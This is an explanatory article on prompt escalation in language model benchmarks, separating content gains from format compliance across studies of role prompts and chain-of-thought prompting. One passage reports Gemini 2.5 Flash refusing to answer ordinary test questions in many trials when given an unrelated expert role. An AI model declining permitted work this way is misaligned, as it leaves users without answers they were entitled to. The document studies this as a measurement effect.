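# Does a Stronger Prompt Reveal Latent Capability or Only Format Compliance in Language Model Evaluations?

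## What a higher score under a stronger prompt can mean

A language model is a program that continues a text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Researchers measure models' abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key. They put each question to the model inside a prompt, the text that the model receives. The wording of the prompt affects the score, so evaluators often run the same questions under successively stronger prompts. This is called prompt escalation, and each step is a prompt level. A typical series has three levels: a plain instruction, then a role prompt, which assigns the model an identity such as a mathematics expert, then a request for a chain of thought, the reasoning steps a model writes before its answer. *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (Loweimi, Daneshvar and colleagues, 2026) describes another series,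 a "prompt escalation ladder" that runs from a direct request through a fuller brief and a round of critique to rules for models that use tools.

When the score rises from one level to the next, the stronger prompt may have brought out ability that the plain one did not. The model may also only have started writing its answers in the form the grading program expects, which is format compliance. There are other possible explanations, and we cannot tell them apart from the score alone.

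### From a prompt to a score

In an invented problem, a school buys 8 boxes of 12 pencils, gives 4 pencils to each of 17 pupils and divides the rest equally between 2 teachers. The question is how many pencils each teacher gets. The solution takes four steps (96 bought, 68 handed out, 28 left, 14 each), and the answer key lists 14. The plain prompt contains only the problem. The role prompt puts "You are an expert mathematician" before it. The strongest prompt adds a request to think step by step and to write the result after the word "Answer".

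Suppose the plain prompt yields "Each teacher gets 14 pencils", while the step-by-step prompt yields four lines of arithmetic and then "Answer: 14". A program called the answer extractor searches each output for the final answer. If it accepts only a number after "Answer:", it finds nothing in the plain output, so that output counts as wrong and the step-by-step output counts as right. The score on this question rises from 0 to 1 even though the answer is the same. Suppose instead that the plain prompt had yielded "Answer: 28" because the model left out the last division. The score would again rise from 0 to 1, this time because the answer improved. An evaluator who keeps only the scores cannot tell which of these happened.

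Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, describes an evaluation as a chain of prompt, generated text, extractor, normalized answer and score, and measures how much single links can change the result. (Normalizing means, for instance, treating "14.0" and "14" as equal.) One experiment applied different extractors to byte-identical outputs from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems. Taking the last number in each text gave 90.37% accuracy, and taking the number after a fixed marker gave 87.87%. A looser rule, which matched phrases such as "answer is" and terminal equals signs, gave 54.59% because it sometimes picked up intermediate arithmetic.

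The limit on output length also affects scores, especially under stronger prompts, because asking for steps makes outputs longer. The same model scored 0.08% on GSM8K with a limit of 8 new tokens and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. When Verma switched on the model's reasoning mode and allowed 256 tokens in total, the reasoning used them all and accuracy was 8.4%. A stronger prompt can therefore lower a score without any loss of ability. The exact sizes of these effects are specific to one small model on one benchmark.

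The developer's training also affects how much a prompt can still add. A base model has learned only to predict the next token of ordinary text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with another question. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further on requests and suitable responses, and usually does what the prompt asks. A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers, whether or not the prompt requests one. Developers often build reasoning models using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts problems, mostly in mathematics and code, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful kind of output more likely. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) points out that a model can learn from this where to write its answer as well as how to find it.

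### Capability and performance

Performance is what a model does in a particular test, and capability is what it is able to do. *Machine Psychology* (Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) connects this distinction with the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1965 work and with the everyday observation that people make mistakes in easy sums and speak ungrammatically, yet nobody concludes that they lack arithmetic or grammar. Latent capability is ability that a model has but does not show under the prompt or procedure in use. Elicitation is any method of making the model show it, including better prompts, repeated sampling, tools or a small amount of extra training.

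"Able to" needs a definition before anyone can measure it. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) narrowly defines capability as the chance of at least one right answer in k attempts, and accuracy as the chance of a right answer in one attempt. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then k independent attempts succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves the pencil problem once in twenty tries has an accuracy of 5% on it, but about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 tries. Later work calls an answer reachable if a stated search finds it within a fixed budget. Success within many attempts is informative only where lucky guesses are rare, because blind guessing on a four-option question also hits the right letter within ten tries about 94% of the time.

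A model's failures are weaker evidence of a missing capability than they seem. Gwern (2020), a pseudonymous essayist, reminded users of OpenAI's GPT-3 that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence", and added that he had usually found a prompt that worked in the end. If the true success rate is p, K attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/K. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) applies this bound to 128 attempts. A model that fails all of them could still have a success rate of up to about 2.3%. At that rate, another hundred attempts would include at least one success about 90% of the time.

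The bound applies only to the prompt that produced the failures, since a different prompt has its own success rate. So "the model cannot do this" is shorthand for "the model did not do this under the methods tried". *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, concludes more generally that a capability claim that doesn't state the elicitation method is only a claim about a testing configuration. Failure after many serious and varied attempts makes it more likely that the model lacks the capability, but doesn't prove it.

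A correct answer can also mislead, because the pencil problem may have been in the training data and the model may have repeated the answer. Hagendorff and colleagues argue that whether a behaviour reliably implies an ability depends on controls that rule out other ways of producing that behaviour. The simplest control here is to change the numbers, for example to 9 boxes and 19 pupils. A model that can do the arithmetic should still answer correctly, whereas a memorized 14 will now be wrong.

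### Five explanations of a rise

Evaluators usually hope a higher score means that the stronger prompt drew out unused ability. The model may be able to do all four steps but tend to stop at 28 when given only the bare problem. To check, an evaluator can run the plain prompt a hundred times instead of once. If 14 appears clearly more often than guessing would produce it, the model had the ability before anyone asked for steps. A hundred outputs without a 14 would not show that the ability is absent, for the reasons just given.

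The score may instead rise because the extractor can find more of the model's answers. One control is to rescore the saved outputs from both prompts with an extractor, or a human reader, that accepts a stated answer wherever it appears. This doesn't require running the model again. A second control adds the instruction to write "Answer:" to the plain prompt, so that both prompts request the same format.

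Some of the gain could also come from the amount of text the model writes before its answer. A standard language model performs roughly the same amount of computation for each token it writes, and each new token can draw on the ones before it. Two hundred tokens of working therefore add two hundred rounds of computation before the answer, and these extra rounds could raise the score regardless of the reasoning that the words express. A control for this would have the model write something equally long and irrelevant before its answer, such as a row of dots, to see whether the score still rises. Verma's length limits are not evidence on this point, because going from 8 tokens to 1,024 let the model finish its sentences, and going from 1,024 to 4,096 left the average output near 290 tokens and accuracy at about 93%, so the model hardly used the additional room. If filler did raise the score,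 the ability would be real in a sense but available only with more computation, and whether to call it latent would depend on what the test allows.

A stronger prompt can also raise the score by solving part of the problem. "Find out how many pencils are left before you divide" gives away a step that the problem was meant to test, and worked examples can give away a whole method. A model that succeeds only with the hint has shown that it can follow a plan, but not that it can make one. To check for this, an evaluator can give the same hint at every prompt level, or reduce the stronger prompt to wording that would fit any problem, and see how much of the increase remains.

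The last explanation is that the evaluator tried more versions of the strong prompt than of the plain one. Small changes to a prompt can matter a great deal. Verma put the same five worked examples in five different orders before 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic and professional subjects, and accuracy ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%. Someone who tries five versions of the strong prompt and one of the plain prompt, then reports the best of each, gives the strong prompt five chances at a high score. Luck adds to the advantage. If twenty equally good prompts, each right half the time, are scored independently on 100 questions apiece, the best score will be about 59% on average. Evaluators can correct for this by trying as many variants of the plain prompt as of the strong one, choosing the best of each on one set of questions, and reporting its score on another.

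In practice, these causes occur together. The strongest pencil prompt asks for reasoning, lengthens the output and specifies where the answer goes, all in one sentence. Comparing results from that prompt with results from the bare problem doesn't show which of the three mattered. To find out, the evaluator has to add them one at a time.

### Content gain and format gain

Readability is the easiest of these causes to measure. Suppose an evaluator gives a model 100 questions under both a plain and a stronger prompt, then scores all 200 outputs twice, once with the benchmark's extractor and once with a careful reader who accepts any clearly stated answer. The figures are invented.

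| Correct answers out of 100 | Plain prompt | Stronger prompt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted by the extractor | 42 | 72 | 30 |
| Counted by the reader | 70 | 73 | 3 |
| Missed by the extractor | 28 | 1 | |

The extractor's score rises by 30 points. The reader finds 3 more correct answers, which is the content gain. The remaining 27 points, 90% of the rise, are the format gain. They come from the drop shown in the bottom row of the table, where the stronger prompt cut the number of correct answers that the extractor missed from 28 to 1. Lyu uses this subtraction to compare base models with their RLVR-trained successors, and found that most of the multiple-choice gain on four such pairs was format gain. The same method applies to two prompts for one model.

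The result is reliable only if the second reading applies the same rules to both sets of outputs. Lyu's extractor counts an output without a stated answer as wrong rather than dropping the question, because dropping hard questions could inflate accuracy. It also helps to report the extraction rate, the share of outputs in which an extractor finds any answer. If that rate jumps between two prompts, format may account for the higher score.

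The 3-point content gain could come from unused ability, extra computation, a hint in the prompt or a lucky choice among prompts. On 100 questions, a difference that small could also easily be chance, so the gain is not yet a measure of latent capability.

### Undercount and overcount

In the invented example, the reported gain is far too large because the extractor's score of 42 under the plain prompt is too low. It understates how well the model can do the task that the test's designers want to measure. The score of 72 under the stronger prompt is about right, so the stronger prompt mostly corrected an undercount rather than inflating the score. This judgement depends on the purpose of the test. If another program has to use the answers and accepts only one form, 42 may be exactly the number that the program's owner needs.

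An overcount is a score above what the model can do, and it happens when incorrect work gets credit. A model might calculate that 98 pencils were bought and 70 handed out, both wrong, then subtract to get 28 and halve it to get 14. Both the extractor and the careful reader accept this because the final answer matches the key. Rereading the answers won't expose the error, so someone has to check the steps or change the numbers in the problem.

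Accuracy can both overcount and undercount what models grasp on the same benchmark. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave models 480 puzzles in which the solver sees a few grids of coloured cells before and after a transformation, states the rule and applies it to a new grid. With the grids written out as numbers, OpenAI's o3 got 77.1% right at medium reasoning effort, against 73% for people who saw pictures. Some correct grids rested on rules that the puzzles' designers never intended. In one puzzle the intended rule was to return the colour in the middle, but Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 took the rarest colour codes, sorted them and returned the second smallest, which happened to be correct. Accuracy overcounts if it is meant to measure whether a model grasps "middle", but not if it is meant to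 measure only whether the finished grid is correct, and Beger and colleagues do not call such rules wrong. When o3 received the puzzles as pictures, without tools, its accuracy fell to 5.6%, but a substantial share of the models' rules for the pictures still captured the intended idea, so accuracy undercounted how often they grasped it.

Correcting an undercount requires more lenient scoring, while correcting an overcount requires stricter scoring. An evaluator who discovers the 28 missed answers and starts accepting any text that contains the correct number will also pass an output that mentions the correct answer, 14, but gives 28 as its final answer.

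## Telling the model to be an expert

A role prompt usually gives the model none of the facts it needs to answer the question. Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2023) reported in *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* that it still improves reasoning. They tested gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, on 12 sets of questions that involved arithmetic, common sense, manipulating symbols, and tracking dates and objects.

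Their prompt takes two stages to build. The experimenter first writes a role that suits the task, such as an excellent mathematics teacher speaking to a student, sends it to the model several times and keeps the reply that takes up the role most fully. The role, the chosen reply and the question then go to the model together, and the same role and reply precede every question of that kind. The plain prompt has only the question. The role prompt beat it on ten of the 12 sets and came within 0.3 points on the other two, where the plain prompt already scored above 97%. Six of the sets show the range (figures are percentages correct):

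| Question set | Plain prompt | Role prompt | "Let's think step by step" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of several words | 23.8 | 84.2 | 53.2 |
| Following a series of coin flips | 55.2 | 89.4 | 98.8 |
| Tracking objects that people swap | 38.7 | 67.7 | 73.5 |
| AQuA, algebra with five options | 53.5 | 63.8 | 53.9 |
| SVAMP, short word problems | 75.3 | 83.8 | 76.3 |
| GSM8K, school word problems | 76.0 | 78.2 | 79.6 |

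Format compliance is unlikely to explain gains this large. After each output, Kong and colleagues sent the question and the output back to the model with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" and took the answer from the continuation, so an output from the plain prompt could still count as correct even if it stated its result in an unusual way.

### The role as a request for steps

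Kong and colleagues suggest that the role works as an "implicit" trigger for a chain of thought. Their results fit this fairly well. On last letters, coin flips and swapped objects, the model did not write out its reasoning under the plain prompt, and the role raised accuracy by 41 points on average. On the other nine datasets, where it already wrote out steps, the average gain was about 3 points. An explicit request for steps did better than the role on coin flips and swapped objects.

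However, their roles gave the model more than an identity. For swapped objects, the model was told to be a recorder who would "fully record the whole process", which comes close to telling it how to solve the problem. For last letters, it was told to be a teacher showing students how to form a word from the last letters of other words. The model scored 60.8% with the teacher role alone, 74.2% with a short, generic reply accepting the role, and 84.2% with a reply that restated the task. With longer generic replies it scored between 69.4% and 75.6%, so length alone does not explain the rise to 84.2%, but stating the task a second time might.

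Picking the best of several wordings probably also helped the mathematics-teacher prompt. Kong and colleagues tried four wordings of it on AQuA but only one of the plain prompt. The four scored 57.1%, 60.2%, 61.4% and 63.8%, and the main results use the highest-scoring one.

The expertise named in the role seems to have mattered less than one would expect. An "experienced farmer" scored 59.8% on AQuA and 82.2% on SVAMP. Compared with the plain prompt, the farmer role gained about 6 points on AQuA, where the teacher role gained 10, and 7 points on SVAMP, where the teacher gained 8.5. A doctor role scored lower than the farmer on both. Roles that described poor students scored below the plain prompt, but they were close to instructions to make errors. The "math rookie" prompt describes the model as always making mistakes.

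Kong and colleagues also sampled ten answers to each question and took the most common one, which helps show whether the ability was latent. Under the plain prompt, this voting raised AQuA accuracy from 53.5% to 61.0%, roughly three quarters of the gain from adding the role. Many of the right answers were already among the model's outputs under the plain prompt. On coin flips, voting left the plain score at 55.2%, barely better than guessing yes or no. On that task the model needed to write out the steps, and the role was one way to make it do so.

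Kong and colleagues also found gains, mostly of a few points, on the open models Llama 2 and Vicuna. Small models released later did not show these gains. In *Persona Switch*, Kim, Yang and Jung (2026) tested the same role prompts on five of the same question sets. Average accuracy fell from 41.0% to 35.9% for Gemma-2 2B, from 60.5% to 57.6% for Llama-3.2 3B, and from 69.7% to 67.6% for Llama-3.1 8B. On AQuA, where ChatGPT had gained 10 points, the three models lost about 4, 11 and 10 points respectively.

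Each prompt nevertheless solved some questions that the other missed. Kim and colleagues used this by having the model write the next step of a solution under both prompts and keeping the step it was more confident in, judged by the gap between its two most probable tokens at each point. The averages rose to 44.1%, 65.6% and 74.5%, 3 to 5 points above the best single method for each model. Choosing between the two steps at random gave 40.6%, 61.5% and 71.5%, so the confidence rule accounts for 3 to 4 points. The role supplies no information about the problem, as Kim and colleagues stress, so the steps that appeared only under the role were ones the model could already produce. On these models, the role mostly changed which questions were answered correctly, and it reduced the total number of correct answers.

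### Expert roles on hard factual questions

*Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), from Wharton's Generative AI Labs, tested one-sentence expert roles on newer models and harder questions. The six models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They answered the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test in biology, physics and chemistry on which people with doctorates in the field score about 65%. They also answered 300 MMLU-Pro questions on engineering, law and chemistry, each with ten options.

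There were 12 prompt conditions. One had no role, and eight made the model "a world-class expert" in physics, chemistry, biology, engineering, law, mathematics, economics or history. The other three made it a layperson, a young child who "sometimes mixes things up", or a four-year-old toddler "who thinks the moon is made of cheese". Each model answered each question 25 times under each condition used, which gives 4,950 answers per prompt and model on GPQA Diamond and 7,500 on MMLU-Pro. The repetition matters because answers to the same hard question vary a good deal. The condition without a role wasn't completely free of one, because the study's standard system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes the question) already called the model "a very intelligent assistant".

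On GPQA Diamond, no expert role significantly improved any model's accuracy. The only significant gain came from the young child role, which raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 9.8 percentage points (interval 2.9 to 16.4). This is weak evidence of a real effect, because it is a single gain among dozens of comparisons and comes from a role that should lower accuracy. All three low-knowledge roles lowered o4-mini's accuracy, and the toddler role also lowered GPT-4o's.

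Results on MMLU-Pro were similar, except for one model. Five expert roles raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score, with the engineering expert adding 8.9 points (interval 3.3 to 14.8). None of the other five models gained significantly from any expert role, and Basil and colleagues counted nine significant losses. Because Gemini 2.0 Flash's successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did not show the same gains, they treat them as a quirk of one model.

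They also sorted the expert roles by how closely each matched the question's subject. For a physics question, the model might be told it was an expert in physics, in a neighbouring field such as mathematics, or in an unrelated field such as economics. On GPQA Diamond, none of the three kinds of role did significantly better than no role. If expert roles drew out unused knowledge of a subject, the matching role should have produced a gain.

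These results don't directly contradict the 2023 ones. The roles were single sentences without the chosen reply, and the questions depend more on specialist knowledge than coin flips do. The models had also changed. Lennart Meincke, a co-author of the Wharton study, told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's publication, that people expected personas to help when language models first appeared, "but it matters less today". One possible reason, based on the pattern in the 2023 results, is that a role helps mainly by getting the model to write out steps. It would then do little for models that already do so, such as the reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini.

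### Losses that come from refusing

Some of the losses in the Wharton study came from refusals rather than wrong answers. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was assigned the role of an expert in an unrelated field, it declined to answer in an average of 10.56 of 25 trials per question, usually citing a lack of relevant expertise. A refusal earns no credit, so the score falls even if the model's capability is unchanged.

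Refusals alone could cause a very large loss in score, because the score is the share of trials answered multiplied by the accuracy on those trials. If the model refused 42% of trials and its accuracy on the rest were unchanged, it would keep 58% of its original score, so a score of 60%, for example, would drop to about 35%. The loss would be smaller if the model refused mainly on questions it would have got wrong, and larger if it refused mainly on those it would have got right. The size of the loss therefore doesn't show whether the remaining answers also got worse. An evaluator can check this by using the 25 repetitions to compare, question by question, the accuracy of the answered trials with the accuracy under no role.

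Basil and colleagues describe these frequent refusals only for Gemini 2.5 Flash under mismatched roles, so we can't assume they explain the other losses. The toddler role probably lowered scores on o4-mini and GPT-4o because the models followed the instruction to be a confused four-year-old, which isn't a loss of knowledge either.

### A loss without any written answer

In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) at the University of Southern California tested roles on MMLU and found losses in accuracy. They gave the model five worked examples and the question, then took whichever of A, B, C and D it rated most probable as the next token as its answer. Because the model wrote no text, neither extraction errors nor refusals can explain the losses.

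Summaries of this study correctly quote a fall in accuracy from 71.6% to 68.0%, but that is the result for the mildest version of the role, a label of about five tokens such as "You are a mathematician". A description of about 150 tokens lowered accuracy to 66.3%. The paper also compares five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and their losses differ widely. A role matched to the subject lowered accuracy from 59.8% to 58.4% for Mistral-7B, from 71.7% to 69.0% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 68.4% to 46.3% for Llama-3.1-8B.

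Hu and colleagues suggest that a role puts the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recall of what it learned in pretraining. This could be right, but several of their results suggest a cause less specific to expertise. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 49.1% across all 12 roles, suitable or not, slightly better than with the matched expert. Removing its usual system prompt without adding a role lowered its score by 4.4 points, more than the 3.6-point drop in the much-quoted result.

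The strangest result is Llama-3.1-8B's drop from 77.3% to 21.8% in the social sciences, below the roughly 25% expected from blind guessing among four options. The role in that test was a "helpful assistant", which Hu and colleagues used for subjects without an expert of their own. The same role left the model at 68.0% on their "Other" subjects. Being called helpful would not erase most of the model's knowledge of economics and psychology, so the added text more probably disrupted how it chose among the letters, for instance by making it favour one letter throughout.

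The scoring method also prevents the model from writing out steps, and Kong and colleagues think roles help by prompting it to do so. The study shows that a role can disturb small models' immediate choice among four letters. It leaves open whether a role would still make their answers worse if they could reason first.

### A kindergartener who can factor polynomials

The opposite experiment assigns a role well below the model's level. A run without a role shows that the model has the ability, so the evaluator can see whether the role removes it. Sarapat, Ruangtanusak and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this in *When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus*. It has 1,568 four-option questions, mostly from New York State school examinations, with 392 at each of four levels: elementary, intermediate, high school and A-level. The six roles are kindergartener, primary school student, middle school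 student, high school student, college student and university teacher. All the questions are above the kindergartener's level but within the college student's and the teacher's.

The bare instruction "You are a" followed by the role hardly changed accuracy. Over all questions and roles, Gemma-4-E4B scored 88.4% with a role and 89.0% without one, Qwen3.5-4B 91.5% and 91.6%, and OLMo-3-7B-Think 85.3% and 85.9%. Sarapat and colleagues then tried seven more prompts, most of which ask the model more directly to stay at the level of its role. The table gives the percentage of questions above the role's level that each model still answered correctly.

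| Prompt | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role only | 84.4 | 89.8 | 81.1 |
| Role with a description of its abilities and style | 83.0 | 87.3 | 80.8 |
| Model reasoning in the role's voice, with an order to guess when the question is too hard | 66.7 | 73.3 | 78.6 |
| Rules against using knowledge beyond the role | 51.9 | 65.1 | 80.5 |
| Instruction to answer "idk" when the question is too hard | 37.2 | 43.4 | 80.2 |
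| The same, with a syllabus for the role | 55.5 | 69.6 | 81.5 |
| Rules, "idk" and a pre-written opening for the model's reasoning | 49.8 | 52.7 | 24.9 |
| The same, with a syllabus | 56.8 | 46.4 | 37.3 |

In one example, the bare role changed how Qwen3.5-4B presented its answer but not the algebra. The model was given the role of a kindergartener and had to find a factor of x⁴ − x³ − 11x² + 5x + 30. Its reasoning text included a remark that a kindergartener could not do this, followed by a plan to "make the tone childish but the math precise". The model substituted −2 for x, got zero and correctly picked x + 2. The final answer presented the same calculation as a puzzle, with exclamation marks.

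The prompts that produce the low figures further down the table lower the score largely by getting the model to decline or guess, so those figures are not evidence that the model lost the ability. The extractor accepts only a single letter from A to D in a marked box, so "idk" counts as a wrong answer. The prompts are also imprecise, because they affect questions within the role's level as well as those beyond it. The pre-written opening, which has the model say it will not try questions beyond its role, cut OLMo's accuracy on questions within the role's level from 88.1% to 51.1%.

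This benchmark cannot settle what an expert role does, because an expert role might add ability even if a young pupil's role fails to suppress it. But the results count against the common idea that a model answers at the level of the role it is playing, and so performs below its ability until a prompt calls it an expert. Three models told only that they were a young pupil still answered far above that level. The toddler prompt in the Wharton study did lower scores, but it describes a false belief as well as an age, so it is closer to an instruction to answer wrongly.

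### Tone, audience and safety

Many uses of roles are unrelated to multiple-choice accuracy. A user may want a reply written for a patient or a contract read with a particular risk in mind. Wharton's *Stop Telling AI Who to Be*, a summary of the research for practitioners, points out that a model asked to respond as a compliance officer flags different risks from one asked to respond as a sales executive. That difference can be useful even if neither reply is more accurate.

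Whether an expert role improves such answers depends on what the reader wants. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions with and without roles, and a second model rated the answers from 1 to 5. The best method of choosing a role raised the average rating for depth of expertise from 3.64 to 3.92 but lowered the clarity rating from 4.90 to 4.55. The average over six qualities barely changed. Answers with roles scored slightly higher on requests for advice, especially in medicine and psychology, and lower on requests to explain a concept. They were also longer and used more specialist terms, which a model acting as judge may score as expertise.

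Roles can also change behaviour that matters more to a developer than a test score. In the study by Hu and colleagues, a "safety monitor" role raised the refusal rate from 53.2% to 70.9% on JailbreakBench, a set of prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. But two reasoning models that had lost their safety training later in development still refused almost nothing under any role, so here too the role seems to have strengthened an existing tendency.

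A role may even lower the score on a test with strict formatting. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran eight models, with and without a role, on tasks from real conversations in which users had assigned one. A judging model rated the answers given with the role as more expert for six of the eight models, by 7 to 20 points, but found little difference for Llama-3.3-70B and no gain for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the tasks also included requirements that a program could check, such as a word limit, a forbidden keyword or a fixed closing phrase, the role reduced compliance in all eight models, by 17 to 30 points. A benchmark that reads answers only after a prescribed marker could record such a drop as a loss of accuracy, so saved outputs need the same rescoring when a role lowers the score as when it raises it.

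## Asking for step-by-step reasoning: the first experiments and their controls

Two studies from 2022 made asking for a chain of thought a standard part of prompting. One gave models worked solutions to imitate, and the other added a single sentence to the question. Both reported gains of 30 points or more on school mathematics. Researchers then removed parts of the prompts or replaced them with nonsense to find out what produced the gains.

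### Worked solutions as examples

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared two prompts that each put eight solved word problems before the test question. In the standard prompt, each example had a question and a closing sentence such as "The answer is 11." The chain-of-thought prompt used the same examples but added the worked arithmetic before that sentence. Both prompts showed the model how to state its answer, so format compliance is unlikely to explain the difference in their results.

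The largest models improved greatly on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Accuracy rose from 17.9% to 56.9% for Google's PaLM (540 billion parameters), from 15.6% to 46.9% for GPT-3 (175 billion), and from 19.7% to 63.1% for Codex, an OpenAI model trained heavily on code. The gain also depended on how many steps a problem took. PaLM scored 94.1% with either prompt on single-operation problems, but rose from 42.2% to 94.7% on MultiArith, where problems take several operations.

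Most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters did worse with worked solutions. The 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 fell from 4.0% to 2.4% on GSM8K. Wei and colleagues noticed that small models wrote fluent but illogical steps, and often repeated themselves or never reached an answer the scoring program could read. Some of the drop in scores may therefore be due to missing or unreadable answers.

Results also depended on who wrote the worked examples. On a coin-flip task, Google's LaMDA scored 99.6% with one person's examples and 71.4% with another's. Two co-authors could not write examples that got a model to reverse a list of five items, but a third wrote a chain of thought that let the model do it perfectly. An evaluator who had tried only the first two co-authors' prompts would have recorded the ability as missing.

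### Equations, dots and late explanations

A worked solution supplies an equation, makes the output longer and may remind the model of relevant knowledge. Wei and colleagues tested these effects separately on LaMDA with 137 billion parameters by changing what the examples contained. In the fourth row of the table, dots replace the steps, one for each character in the equation. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

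| Content of the examples | GSM8K | SVAMP | MAWPS | Last letters | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5 | 29.5 | 43.2 | 5.8 | 49.0 |
| Steps, then answer | 14.3 | 36.7 | 57.9 | 77.5 | 99.6 |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4 | 35.1 | 50.1 | | |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4 | 28.0 | 41.3 | 7.2 | 50.7 |
| Answer, then steps | 6.1 | 30.7 | 43.6 | 0.0 | 50.2 |

The equation alone produced more than three quarters of the gain on SVAMP, whose problems take only a step or two, but none of the gain on GSM8K. One GSM8K problem describes a ping-pong player who scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the next 20. When asked for an equation, LaMDA wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25 and answered 6. Writing the steps in words helped it translate the problem into arithmetic, and it worked out that the second period brought 5 points and answered 9.

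The dots left scores roughly where they were, which Wei and colleagues took as evidence that extra computation alone does not explain the gain. This test was weak because the dots gave the model less additional computation than the steps did. The equation 5 + 6 = 11 has ten characters, counting spaces, while the worked solution it comes from is about 20 words long. LaMDA had also presumably never learned to use a row of dots.

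Putting the steps after the answer is a better control. The prompt contains the same worked solutions, but the model can write its own steps only after answering. Accuracy fell to about the level of the answer-only prompt, and to zero on the last-letters task. The gain therefore depended on the steps the model wrote before answering, and seeing good solutions was not enough.

### A single sentence, and a second prompt to read the answer

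In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) gave the model no examples. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model continue. On MultiArith, text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, scored 17.7% without the sentence and 78.7% with it. On GSM8K, it scored 10.4% without the sentence and 40.7% with it. PaLM gained about 41 points on MultiArith and 31 on GSM8K.

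A prompt without examples doesn't show the model how to state its answer. Kojima and colleagues therefore used a second prompt to ask for the final answer, as Kong and colleagues later did in their role experiments. On arithmetic questions, Kojima's group took the first number in the reply. The plain prompt ended with nearly the same request, so neither score depended on the model putting its answer in a readable form without being asked.

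In the plain prompt, however, that request came directly after the question, so the model had to answer at once. The experiment therefore compares an immediate answer with an answer after reasoning. It doesn't show how much the sentence would add for a model that could respond freely and might have written steps anyway.

The wording of the answer phrase also had a large effect on some question sets. Kojima and colleagues repeated the comparison using only "The answer is" instead of phrases that named the format, such as "The answer (Yes or No) is".

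| Question set | Plain, format named | Steps, format named | Plain, bare phrase | Steps, bare phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 17.7 | 78.7 | 22.7 | 79.3 |
| GSM8K | 10.4 | 40.7 | 12.5 | 40.5 |
| Coin flips | 12.8 | 91.4 | 53.8 | 87.8 |
| StrategyQA, yes-or-no questions | 12.7 | 54.8 | 54.3 | 52.3 |

On StrategyQA, asking for steps seems to raise the score by 42 points with one phrase and lower it by 2 with the other. Blind guessing between yes and no would score about 50%, so a score of 12.7% without steps probably means that most outputs contained no "yes" or "no" for the program to find. If so, the apparent 42-point gain comes from format, and Kojima and colleagues did not claim an improvement on questions of this kind. On coin flips, the gain shrinks from 79 points with the first phrase to 34 with the second. The gains on the two arithmetic sets hardly depend on the phrase,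 so they are much better evidence that the steps produced more correct answers.

Kojima and colleagues tried 16 phrases on MultiArith, including "Let's think step by step." The nine that encouraged reasoning scored between 45.7% and 78.7%, compared with 17.7% without any phrase. Irrelevant phrases, such as "Abrakadabra!" and a remark about a good restaurant nearby, scored between 13.1% and 17.5%. The best misleading phrase, "Don't think. Just feel.", reached 18.8%. Adding words to the prompt improved accuracy substantially only when they encouraged the model to reason.

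"Let's think step by step" had the highest score of the 16 phrases, so some of its lead may be luck. But the single word "First," scored 77.3%, so the gain doesn't depend on one wording. The 18.7% score for one of the misleading phrases, "Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer", is hard to interpret, because a model that reasoned well and then followed the instruction would also score badly.

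### Examples with faulty reasoning

If models learn how to reason from worked examples, then examples with bad reasoning should hurt performance. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2022) tested this by rewriting the examples that Wei and colleagues had used. In one of them, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The correct solution adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The faulty version calculates that the sister has 10 more than Leah, adds 35 to get 45, and then subtracts 6, which appears nowhere in the problem. It still reaches the correct answer of 39, but the steps no longer support it.

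On 800 GSM8K questions, text-davinci-002 scored 15.4% when the prompt's examples gave only answers, 48.5% when they included sound reasoning steps, and 39.5% when the steps were faulty. Wang and colleagues describe this as keeping over 80% of the performance, which is true of the total score. Measured against the answer-only score, the faulty steps kept 24 of the 33 points gained, or about 73%. On Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that require combining facts, they kept about 76% of the gain.

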